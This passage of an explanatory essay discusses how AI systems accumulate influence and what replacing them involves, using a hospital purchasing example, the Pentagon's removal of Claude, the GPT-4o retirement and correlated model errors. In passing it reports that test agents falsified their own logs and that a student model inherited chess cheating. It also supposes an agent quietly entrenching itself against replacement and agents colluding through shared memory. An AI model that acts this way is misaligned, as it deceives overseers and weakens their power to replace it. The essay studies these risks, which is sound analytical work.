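In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on traits that matter more than a love of pandas. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. Another teacher cheated in every game of computer chess, for instance by overwriting the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the same model without this training. Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its likeliest next words, which carry more information than finished text.

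Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that it comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, a student trained with the smallest possible add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. But more data strengthened the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA. Full training seems to need far more data to transfer the trait, but large developers also have far more data.

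In all these experiments, researchers deliberately planted a trait and then looked for it. None shows that a commercial model has passed an unplanned preference to its successor, and a preference for certain suppliers might be too weak or too complicated to carry over. Still, a hospital group that moves from one version of a model to the next cannot tell from outside what the old version contributed to the new one. Even if it contributed nothing, the group has reason to expect the two to be similar, since the same company trained both by similar methods and for similar purposes. That similarity is also relevant to whether a successor might share its predecessor's hidden goals.

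### Another developer, the same habits

Switching to another developer's model removes most of that inheritance. It also ends the old developer's power to change prices, behaviour or terms for the whole hospital group at once. But the new model is probably not fully independent of the old one. Kulveit points out that leading models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, and that the same attacks often work on all of them. A change of developer can also leave the memory and the code in place, as Zhao and Zhao's migration from Codex to Claude shows.

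Users' habits are the hardest layer to replace because they are not in the software. After two years, ward managers phrase their requests the way the agents handle best. The pharmacy asks for a ranking before it forms a view, and the director signs with whoever ranks first. If she still checks only one purchase in ten, equally well-informed new agents will have as much real authority as the old ones from their first day, before anyone knows how well they perform.

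Replacing one AI system with another can end the first system's influence without reducing the influence of AI in that role. That may be enough if the old system had bad goals, but it doesn't reduce dependence on AI.

A familiar manner may strengthen the habit. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) observes that people can recognise an AI's way of talking without knowing which model or process produced it. He suggests that users of AI companions may be attached to this character, which can continue while the underlying system changes. Loi's argument is philosophical and he has not tested it, and staff are presumably less attached to a purchasing agent than to a companion. But if he is right, staff would trust a successor with the old name and tone before it had earned that trust. A hospital that wants its buyers to check the new agents closely therefore has some reason to make those agents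 look and sound different from the old ones.

### Ending an agent's service

An organisation can only retire an agent it knows about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents running that nobody had approved, while only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. A company that sells control tools paid for the survey, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call rough. They attribute the problem to agents storing an instruction but not its purpose, so an agent keeps running after the person who wanted it has changed jobs.

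Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of agents as a remedy. Every agent gets a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. Separate monitoring software records what the agent does, because OpenAI's test agents had falsified their own logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the expiry date to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it.

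With the expiry date, somebody has to make the case for keeping an agent that works well, rather than for removing it. Owners may still renew without much thought, as people approve most permission requests. A register entry also covers only an agent's permission to run. For rotation, the entry would have to list the other layers too: which model the agent uses, where its notes are, which templates and scripts it wrote, and what should happen to each when the agent is removed.

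Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that stopping an agent is harder than it sounds. Suppose the hospital's technicians shut down the purchasing agents on a Friday. They cancel the current tasks, withdraw the agents' passwords and close the programs, then check that each step worked. But on Thursday one agent had told a logistics sub-agent to reserve forty infusion pumps, and that request is still in a queue. On Monday the sub-agent turns the reservation into an order, and the pumps arrive even though all three checks were accurate.

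Shutting down everything the agents ever gave work to would also stop authorised work, since the same sub-agent serves the pharmacy under a separate authorisation. Zhu and Wang's procedure first retires the old authority at a recorded moment, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every system that can place an order or move money then blocks requests that depend on the retired authority. The coordinator accounts for each message in transit between systems at the time. Shared sub-agents may continue only with work that another valid authorisation covers. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", and missing evidence never counts as "stopped".

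In tests without real outside services, a scheduled action still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority without setting up barriers. Two runs that retired the authority and set up barriers blocked the action. The procedure does not undo orders that suppliers accepted before the barriers went up, and it cannot certify a supplier whose system does not reliably report which orders it has accepted.

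It also needs records of who delegated what to whom, and these are often missing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources on the chain that runs from a user through an organisation, its main agent and sub-agents to the tools they use. It found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

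A public registry might help with suppliers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, whose grant of authority can be withdrawn. Organisations would be expected to deal only with registered agents. A supplier's system could then check an agent's standing before accepting its order, instead of relying on the hospital to tell every supplier that the agent was no longer in use. The proposal needs legislation and wide adoption, and the paper lists testing it in practice among its open questions.

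### How much carries over

A small model, which is only an illustration and uses invented numbers, shows why the leftovers matter so much. Suppose that an AI system gains *a* points of influence a month and serves for *T* months. Its successor starts with a share *r* of the influence the system had on its last day, and then gains *a* points a month in turn. Influence peaks at the end of each term. If *P*ₙ is the peak in term *n*, then

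*P*ₙ = *aT* + *rP*ₙ₋₁

and over many terms the peak approaches *aT*/(1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1.

Suppose each AI system gains 2 points of influence a month and is replaced after six months. If none of that influence carries over to the next system, it never exceeds 12 points. If half carries over, the long-run peak is 24 points, and if nine-tenths does, it is 120. At the 120-point peak, each replacement removes 12 points, and the next system regains them within its term.

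Halving the term to three months when *r* is 0.9 lowers the peak only to 60 points. Lowering *r* to 0.8 with six-month terms has the same effect. To reach 24 points by shortening terms alone, the hospital group would have to replace its agents about every five weeks. It could also reach that level with six-month terms by clearing out enough notes, templates and habits to lower *r* to 0.5.

The effects of high carry-over also appear slowly. With *r* at 0.9, the first peak is 12 points and the second is about 23. Influence takes seven terms, or three and a half years, to pass half its long-run level. An organisation that judged its rotation policy after the first year would think it was working well.

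The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that influence grows in a straight line, but growth must eventually stop because agents cannot settle more than all of the purchases. It also uses a single *r* for both notes that a technician can delete in an afternoon and habits that may take years to change. Finally, it treats inherited influence as equally worrying whatever the successor does with it, although a successor that ranks suppliers quite differently would undo some of its predecessor's influence.

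The most important omission is probably that *r* may depend on *T*. Staff who face a handover every three months have good reason to write thorough notes, standardise templates and make the new agents behave like the old ones. If halving the term raised *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, the long-run peak would still be 120, and the group would have paid for twice as many replacements without lowering it.

The hospital group could estimate part of *r* by comparing how often the director accepts the new agents' first choice in their first week with how often she accepted the old agents' first choice in their last week. If the two rates are nearly the same, her habits have carried over almost entirely.

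## What does it cost to replace an AI system that people rely on?

Wiping an old AI system's notes, rebuilding its scripts and breaking its users' habits reduce what carries over to the new system, but they also make the switch slower and more expensive. The best-documented example is the US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2026.

### Why the Pentagon removed Claude

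The cause was a dispute over contract terms, and nobody had accused Claude of gaining too much influence. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". After talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American firm. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon objected to a vendor inserting "itself into the chain of command", which is a concern about the company's influence rather than the model's.

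The case is still useful here because the Pentagon removed a system that worked well and that many users wanted to keep, as rotation would also require. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic had met the requirements for classified networks in late 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them. Staff used it mainly to search and summarise intelligence, and it could not launch a weapon. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting.

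### A deadline that moved

On March 6 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove all Anthropic products, and contractors the same time to stop using them on defence work. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions with no viable alternative. Each exemption also required a plan for limiting the risk. One observer quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) nevertheless expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

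Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27, and Davies's 180 days on September 2. On April 2 Davies sent out a nearly identical memo that restarted the count and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) made the new date widely known only in July. The delay was only a month, but few people noticed it at the time, and it took only a memo, unlike a president's attempt to outstay a term limit.

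Passing the order down took up part of the time. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until May 21. On July 9 its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense noted that even listing the uses could be hard, because software firms build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude.

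### What the staff had to give up

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model was simple. Most of the work lay in what people had built around it. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that staff had gone back to doing some tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code and agents they had made to sift through data. Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

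The replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said that just starting the move for military operations in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

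Some staff delayed the replacement. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, each of which would presumably add to the work of removing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

That was a reasonable bet, because people who delay a removal can save themselves a lot of work if a court or a settlement may reverse it. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In a second case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).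 Rotation on a fixed schedule would weaken the motive to delay, unless staff had learned to expect extensions.

Replacing a system also risks new mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people defer too much to machines, told Scientific American that she expected a slightly higher risk in the early stages. Users who have learned which of Claude's answers need a second look may keep checking for Claude's errors while its successor makes different ones. This suggests that the hospital group's human buyers should check more orders just after a change of agents, which is also when they are busiest.

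### How long the removal took

On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago". Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among those now in use.

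Accounts of when Claude left Maven are hard to reconcile. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reported that a Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. Yet Reuters' sources said the same month that Maven still had to be rebuilt. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing possible successors across its classified systems. These accounts could all be true if Maven's users stopped using Claude at different times, the last of them in early summer. But Michael was defending his own decision and Sankar was speaking for a supplier, so neither is a neutral source.

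If Michael's figure is roughly right, the Pentagon completed most of the removal in just over six months, far less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certification alone. The Pentagon sets many of its own security rules and could speed up approvals. It could also order its staff to comply, and rival developers were eager for the contract. A hospital group has fewer systems to change but much less power over its suppliers. The public accounts show that a fast replacement is possible, but they don't give the total money or working time the removal took.

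Some users were happier after the change. Michael said that people working with Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. New versions had come out in between, so both may have been right, and staff who resist a change may be wrong about what they will lose. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed this to restrictions on the government's platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

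Michael also said it was a mistake to have relied on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute. Lockheed Martin, which said it depended on no single vendor, had predicted "minimal impacts" from the start. Buying from several developers can limit disruption, but it may not limit AI influence. Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). A second replacement should therefore cost less than the first.

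Replacing a model is easier when the prompts, workflows and habits around it stay in place, but influence carries over through those layers. Easier replacement may also shift dependence from the model to the platform. A customer who can change models in an afternoon because Palantir makes it easy will find it harder to leave Palantir.

The removal also did not make the Pentagon rely less on AI. Another official told Vincent that a new rule bars staff from bringing in work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

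### Users who wanted the old model back

At the Pentagon, replacement was difficult mostly because of software and procedures. OpenAI instead met resistance from users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, the model many people had been talking to in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Paying subscribers could use GPT-4o for another six months.

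*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% mentioned practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The percentages cover only protesters' posts, so they cannot show how common either was among all users. But they suggest that an organisation could document every workflow and still meet resistance.

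*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) concludes from the same protest that people make a model more valuable to themselves through long use, so a newer version is not automatically an effective replacement. Someone who has spent a year learning how to get good stories out of GPT-4o loses the benefit of that knowledge, even if GPT-5 writes better stories.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates demand, because people on the free plan could no longer choose the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)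 reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some devoted users began building their own versions.

The six months of overlap probably made the second attempt easier. OpenAI also said that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made the move workable. If those improvements included the warmth that users missed, OpenAI made replacement easier partly by making the successor more like the old model. A hospital group could win over reluctant buyers in the same way, but it would lose some of the benefit of rotation.

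Users' attachment may also keep a system in service too long. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies might maintain a model for longer than is technically optimal when users are attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering people, users liked it, and some campaigned to keep it, but nothing suggests that the model planned this.

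### Models that no supplier can withdraw

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Some models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which is among the Pentagon's replacements for Claude, have weights that anyone can download. A customer with its own copy can keep running the model indefinitely, and the developer cannot switch it off or force an upgrade.

The customer decides whether to replace such a model, and the cost of replacing it may keep rising. A company that adapts its copy to its own data has to repeat that work with any successor, so it may lose more by giving up a model that is easier to customise.

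A government that wanted many companies to drop such a model would also lack the kind of chain of command the Pentagon used to give its order.

### How entrenchment works

Economists have studied a similar problem among company managers. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that a manager can protect his job by favouring projects that are worth more under him than under anyone else, even when other projects would make the owners richer.

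A simplified version of the argument needs three quantities. Let *V* be the firm's value under the present manager, *U* its value under the best available successor, and *c* the cost of making the change. The owners gain by replacing him only if

*U* − *c* > *V*

so he is safe as long as *V* − *U* + *c* is positive. The larger that sum is, the more pay or freedom he can demand before the owners would do better without him. A project that raises *V* and *U* equally does nothing for his security. A project that raises *V* alone does, provided that a successor could not cheaply undo it.

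Suppose the hospital group can choose between two methods for scoring suppliers. A plain one would save €80,000 a year whoever used it. An elaborate one, fitted to the current agents, would save €50,000 a year with them but only €10,000 with any successor. The group should choose the plain method. If it lets the agents decide and they choose the elaborate one, it loses €30,000 a year in savings. If it then switched to agents that are otherwise just as good, it would lose another €40,000 a year, plus the cost of the switch.

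Drift can produce this result without any motive. An agent writing a scoring script will write one that works well for itself, because it tests the script by running it. Memory showed a similar effect in Goyal and Ray's experiments, where models often did worse with another model's prose notes. Maven's workflows probably became specific to Claude in the same way, as people kept whatever worked. Users add to the effect by learning a model's quirks, and the model's developer has a commercial reason to welcome all of this.

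A system that plans for the long term could do the same on purpose. If two templates saved the hospital the same amount, it might always pick the one that others would find harder to use. It might recommend long leases on equipment that only its own scripts can monitor, or be especially helpful to the ward managers who would complain most if it were replaced. Each choice would have a good explanation, and someone who checked only the savings would find nothing wrong.

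Under drift, some choices make the agents easier to replace and others make them harder, depending on what is convenient. A system trying to avoid replacement would go further, because it would choose whatever made the agents harder to replace every time. That pattern might show up over hundreds of decisions, but only if someone had measured how hard the agents were to replace after each one.

The hospital group could measure that without knowing the agent's motives. Before adopting a new script or template, it could have a human buyer or another developer's model use it for a day, then compare the results. This would give a rough estimate of *U*, which a manager's employer can rarely observe. A script that works well only for the agent that wrote it is expensive to keep, whatever the agent's reason for writing it that way.

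### Ordinary upgrades as partial rotation

One might object that AI systems hardly have time to become entrenched, because developers replace them every few months, usually with better ones, and most customers barely notice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists March 11, 2026 as the date OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, about four months after their release. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business customers' workspaces switch to the newest models automatically and keep older ones only for a limited transition period.

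Upgrades show that changing the weights can be cheap and routine. They also serve part of the purpose of rotation, since a new model may not share the old one's preferences or favour bids that suppliers had tailored to the old model. Upgrades also give customers practice at changing models, which the Pentagon lacked when it depended on one developer.

But an upgrade usually leaves the other layers alone, because customers would complain if they changed. The new version takes over the old one's notes, workflows and permissions, and it often comes from the same lineage, so it may share the old version's tendencies. An upgrade doesn't require anyone to examine what the old version did. The developer also chooses the date, so a hospital's own buyers may not be ready to inspect the work when the upgrade happens.

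The reason for the change also matters. An upgrade, unlike a rotation, brings in a successor because it is more capable, and people tend to trust more capable systems with more authority. A director who let the old agents place orders up to €50,000 might raise the limit for the new ones. In the earlier invented model of carry-over, suppose each version gains 2 points of influence a month, serves for four months and passes on 95% of its influence. The long-run peak is then 160 points, compared with 24 for systems that serve six months and pass on half. The systems replaced more often end up with over six times the influence, even before allowing for better versions gaining it faster.

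A hospital group could still make rotation cheaper by timing it with upgrades, since the developer has already paid for the new model and staff expect some disruption. When the next version arrives, the group could withhold the old agents' notes from the new ones for two weeks, have the new agents rank a sample of past bids from the original records, and ask its buyers to investigate where the rankings differ from the old agents'. It could also reset every spending limit to €5,000 until the new agents had earned a higher one. The purchasing director would have more orders to approve for a while, and some wards might wait longer for their supplies.

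## Do several providers and divided powers stop one AI system from dominating?

A hospital group could keep its purchasing agents rather than rotate them, and try to stop any one of them from becoming indispensable by using several providers or dividing powers among the agents. Adding a second provider mainly keeps the group from depending on one company. Dividing the work should keep an agent from judging its own decisions.

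### What a second provider offers

A group with a single provider can threaten to leave, but both sides know that leaving would interrupt deliveries. The threat is more credible if a second developer's agents already place a third of the orders. Those agents have access to the ordering system, contacts at the suppliers and a record that the group can inspect, so they could probably take over the rest much faster than the Pentagon could replace Claude, the one model it had relied on. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, a second provider lowers the cost of a change, *c*, and lets the group judge what a successor is worth, *U*, before it needs one. A second provider that handles only 2% of orders would do little to help with either.

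The group can also compare answers. Suppose each developer's agents recommend the wrong supplier in 10% of purchases, and in half of those cases the other developer's agents recommend the same wrong one. The two sets of agents then disagree on 10% of purchases. The director has time to investigate one purchase in ten. If she investigates those where the agents disagree, she catches half of each developer's errors, compared with a tenth if she picks purchases at random.

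Comparing two agents' rankings can also backfire, because matching rankings look like confirmation. A busy director will probably sign off on them more readily than on a single ranking. Whether that extra confidence is justified depends on how often the agents make the same mistake.

### How often models make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 faulty invoices and each misses 100. If their errors are independent, about 10 invoices get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the invoices the first one missed, 50 get past both. That is still fewer than the 100 that one reviewer alone would miss, but five times as many as with independent errors.

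Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both shares at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ. Joint misses of 5% correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

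*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much models' errors overlap. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

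When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital group that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes. Models sold under different brands may also be nearly identical. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

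Later studies with newer models found much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. A panel of *k* judges is worth

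*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones, which for these nine models is about 2.2. However many similar models joined the panel, it would never be worth more than 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth roughly twice as much as the models' panel.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. But when at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so a director can use disagreement to decide which cases to check.

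Forecasting may be closer to what purchasing agents do, since ranking suppliers is partly predicting who will deliver on time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

A larger panel doesn't remove the shared blind spots. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. That was more than twice as many shared failures as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed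 on ten of the questions. Choosing a supplier for infusion pumps is more like writing an answer than picking one from a multiple-choice list.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the other models sometimes outvoted the correct ones.

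### Choosing providers that differ

Buying from a different developer protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues paired open models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. Using one method to read the models' judgements from their internal activity, they found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

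In the invoice example, lowering the correlation between the two reviewers' misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Replacing one reviewer with a better one that misses only 5% of faults reduces that share to 2.9%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A hospital group that picks a weaker second provider for the sake of variety may therefore catch fewer errors, although it still gains an alternative if it needs to leave the first provider.

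Using different models helps slightly when they are of similar quality. Chen found that three different models beat three attempts by the best single model by about 2.7 percentage points on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes by groups of models chosen for diversity were wrong 14.4% of the time, versus 15.4% for comparable groups.

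How a model makes decisions may matter more than who built it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another developer shared as many errors with the first judge as one from the same developer did. The gain came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with a more decisive one. The experiment tested only six arrangements, so this is at most a hint.

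Giving agents different information may also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to spread jobs across two services. They did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, because identical inputs led them to make the same choice. The hospital could give one developer's agents the bids and invoices, and the other's the delivery records and complaints from wards. Each group would have less information, but the two would be less likely to go wrong for the same reason.

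Gorbett and colleagues also offer an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The group asks each agent whether supplier A is more reliable than supplier B and, separately, whether B is more reliable than A. An agent that says yes to both has given at least one wrong answer. If both developers' agents say yes to both questions about the same pair of suppliers, they share an error. The test misses agents whose wrong answers are consistent with each other, as a well-trained agent's probably would be.

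Much of the overlap presumably comes from shared training data. Providers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to judgement. If both developers rent computers from the same cloud company, one outage stops both. Many developers also depend on Nvidia's chips, so a shortage could raise prices or slow service at several of them at once. A hospital group that wants to be sure it can switch providers would have to check where each provider's models run, as well as who made them.

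Even two providers that never failed together could leave AI with as much influence as one. Kim and colleagues show this by simulating hiring with the ratings that 20 models gave to real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Similarly, a small supplier could lose every hospital contract in a region because several developers' agents mark down its bids for the same reason, even though no developer dominates the market.

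### Why dividing power should work

James Madison made the classic argument for dividing functions in *Federalist No. 51* in 1788, while urging New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. He feared a "gradual concentration" of powers in one branch of government, which is close to influence accumulation. He argued that written boundaries would not prevent it, and that each branch needed both the legal means to resist the others and officials with a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work loses importance himself, so he has a personal reason to defend the constitution.

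The argument has two conditions. *Federalist 51* says that officials should depend as little as possible on other branches for their pay, because otherwise their independence would be "merely nominal". It also assumes that people in different branches want different things, at least where their own power is at stake.

AI agents may not meet that condition. If the hospital's ranking agents take on more work, the agent that audits them loses no salary or status. If both run on the same weights, they probably share the same inclinations. The group could give the auditor an opposing interest by training or rewarding it for finding faults, much as the Argentine bank's new loan officers gained from exposing problems with old loans. But it would be unwise to copy Madison fully and give the auditor an ambition to protect its own office, because the auditor would then have a reason to resist replacement.

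Economists have found another reason to divide power, which depends on each official lacking some information. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who might agree to hide a firm's secrets in return for a share of its gains. They showed that splitting the monitoring among several regulators can make such deals less damaging, even if no regulator is public-spirited.

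Suppose a supplier has overcharged a hospital for both gloves and saline. If neither overcharge is discovered, the supplier keeps €20,000. If one is discovered, the hospital starts asking questions, and hiding the other is worth only €4,000 to the supplier.

- One inspector who discovers both facts can demand up to €20,000 for her silence. To keep her honest, the hospital would have to offer her a larger reward for reporting them.
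- With two inspectors, each discovers one fact and doesn't know whether the other will report. The supplier is certain to accept a demand only if it is no more than €4,000, since that is all silence may be worth. The hospital can therefore keep both honest with rewards of just over €4,000 each, or about €8,000 in total.

The result depends on inspectors making only demands that the supplier is certain to accept. An inspector willing to risk refusal might ask for more. Laffont and Martimort state this restriction and say that, within it, the result holds under different assumptions about the supplier's preferences and the timing of events.

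The example also fails if the inspectors share what they find, because each would then know as much as a single inspector would. Human officials have to arrange a meeting to do that, but two AI agents may share a memory, read the same files or run on the same weights. A hospital that wants the benefit of using separate agents would therefore have to control what each one can access.

### Proposals for dividing power among AI agents

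*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes one of the most detailed designs. It is meant for agents that belong to different people and do business with one another online, where no single company can impose rules on all of them. The design gives lawmaking to agents, enforcement to ordinary software and judgement to people.

The agents make rules by voting. To organise medical supplies for a region, for example, an agent proposes how to divide the work, and at least four others must support the proposal. Another agent publishes performance data, and the voters take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds and rank all the options. At least 60% must vote. Software then checks the winning proposal against limits, such as the budget, that people have written and agents cannot change. If it passes, it becomes a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that runs automatically when its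 conditions hold.

Agents next bid for the tasks. The software scores each bid on price and the agent's reputation and skills. With at least 15 bidders, it keeps any one agent from taking more than about 63% of the tasks. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must file a digital fingerprint of its activity log, so that it cannot secretly rewrite the log later. Monitoring software freezes work that looks unusual. A panel of at least five people decides whether to lift the freeze, and can fine the agent's owner, who has paid a deposit.

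This division has one clear advantage over a set of AI agents that check each other, which is that a flaw shared by every agent would not automatically compromise the whole system. Fixed software decides which actions take effect, and it has no goals that could lead it to side with an agent. People control the final branch.

Agents still help decide what the other branches see. Ruan and Zhang's design relies on four "clerk" agents, which check identities, run the debates, publish the evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts. The clerks cannot vote, and the design assumes that they are trustworthy. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an agent that selects the evidence before every vote could have more real authority than many of the voters. The design also needs at least one honest branch, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that it offers no defence if the human panel fails and most of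 the agents break the rules.

When the design was published in April 2026, only small pilot studies with mock contracts had been run, and the main experiment, with 200 agents and 40 runs, was still in progress. That experiment replaces the human judges with a fixed set of decision rules, so it cannot show whether real people would keep up with the cases or understand them.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers principles instead of a complete system, using scientific publishing by AI agents as its example. Those who produce work should not evaluate it. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and should record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. Agents should earn editorial authority through their record, and an independent body should hear appeals. Törnberg describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI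 researchers that follows five of the seven principles, and proposes giving similar groups of agents different rules to see which work. The principles are so far hypotheses, but recording judgements separately takes little effort. A hospital could start immediately by having both developers' agents submit rankings before either sees the other's.

### What happens when AI agents share the work

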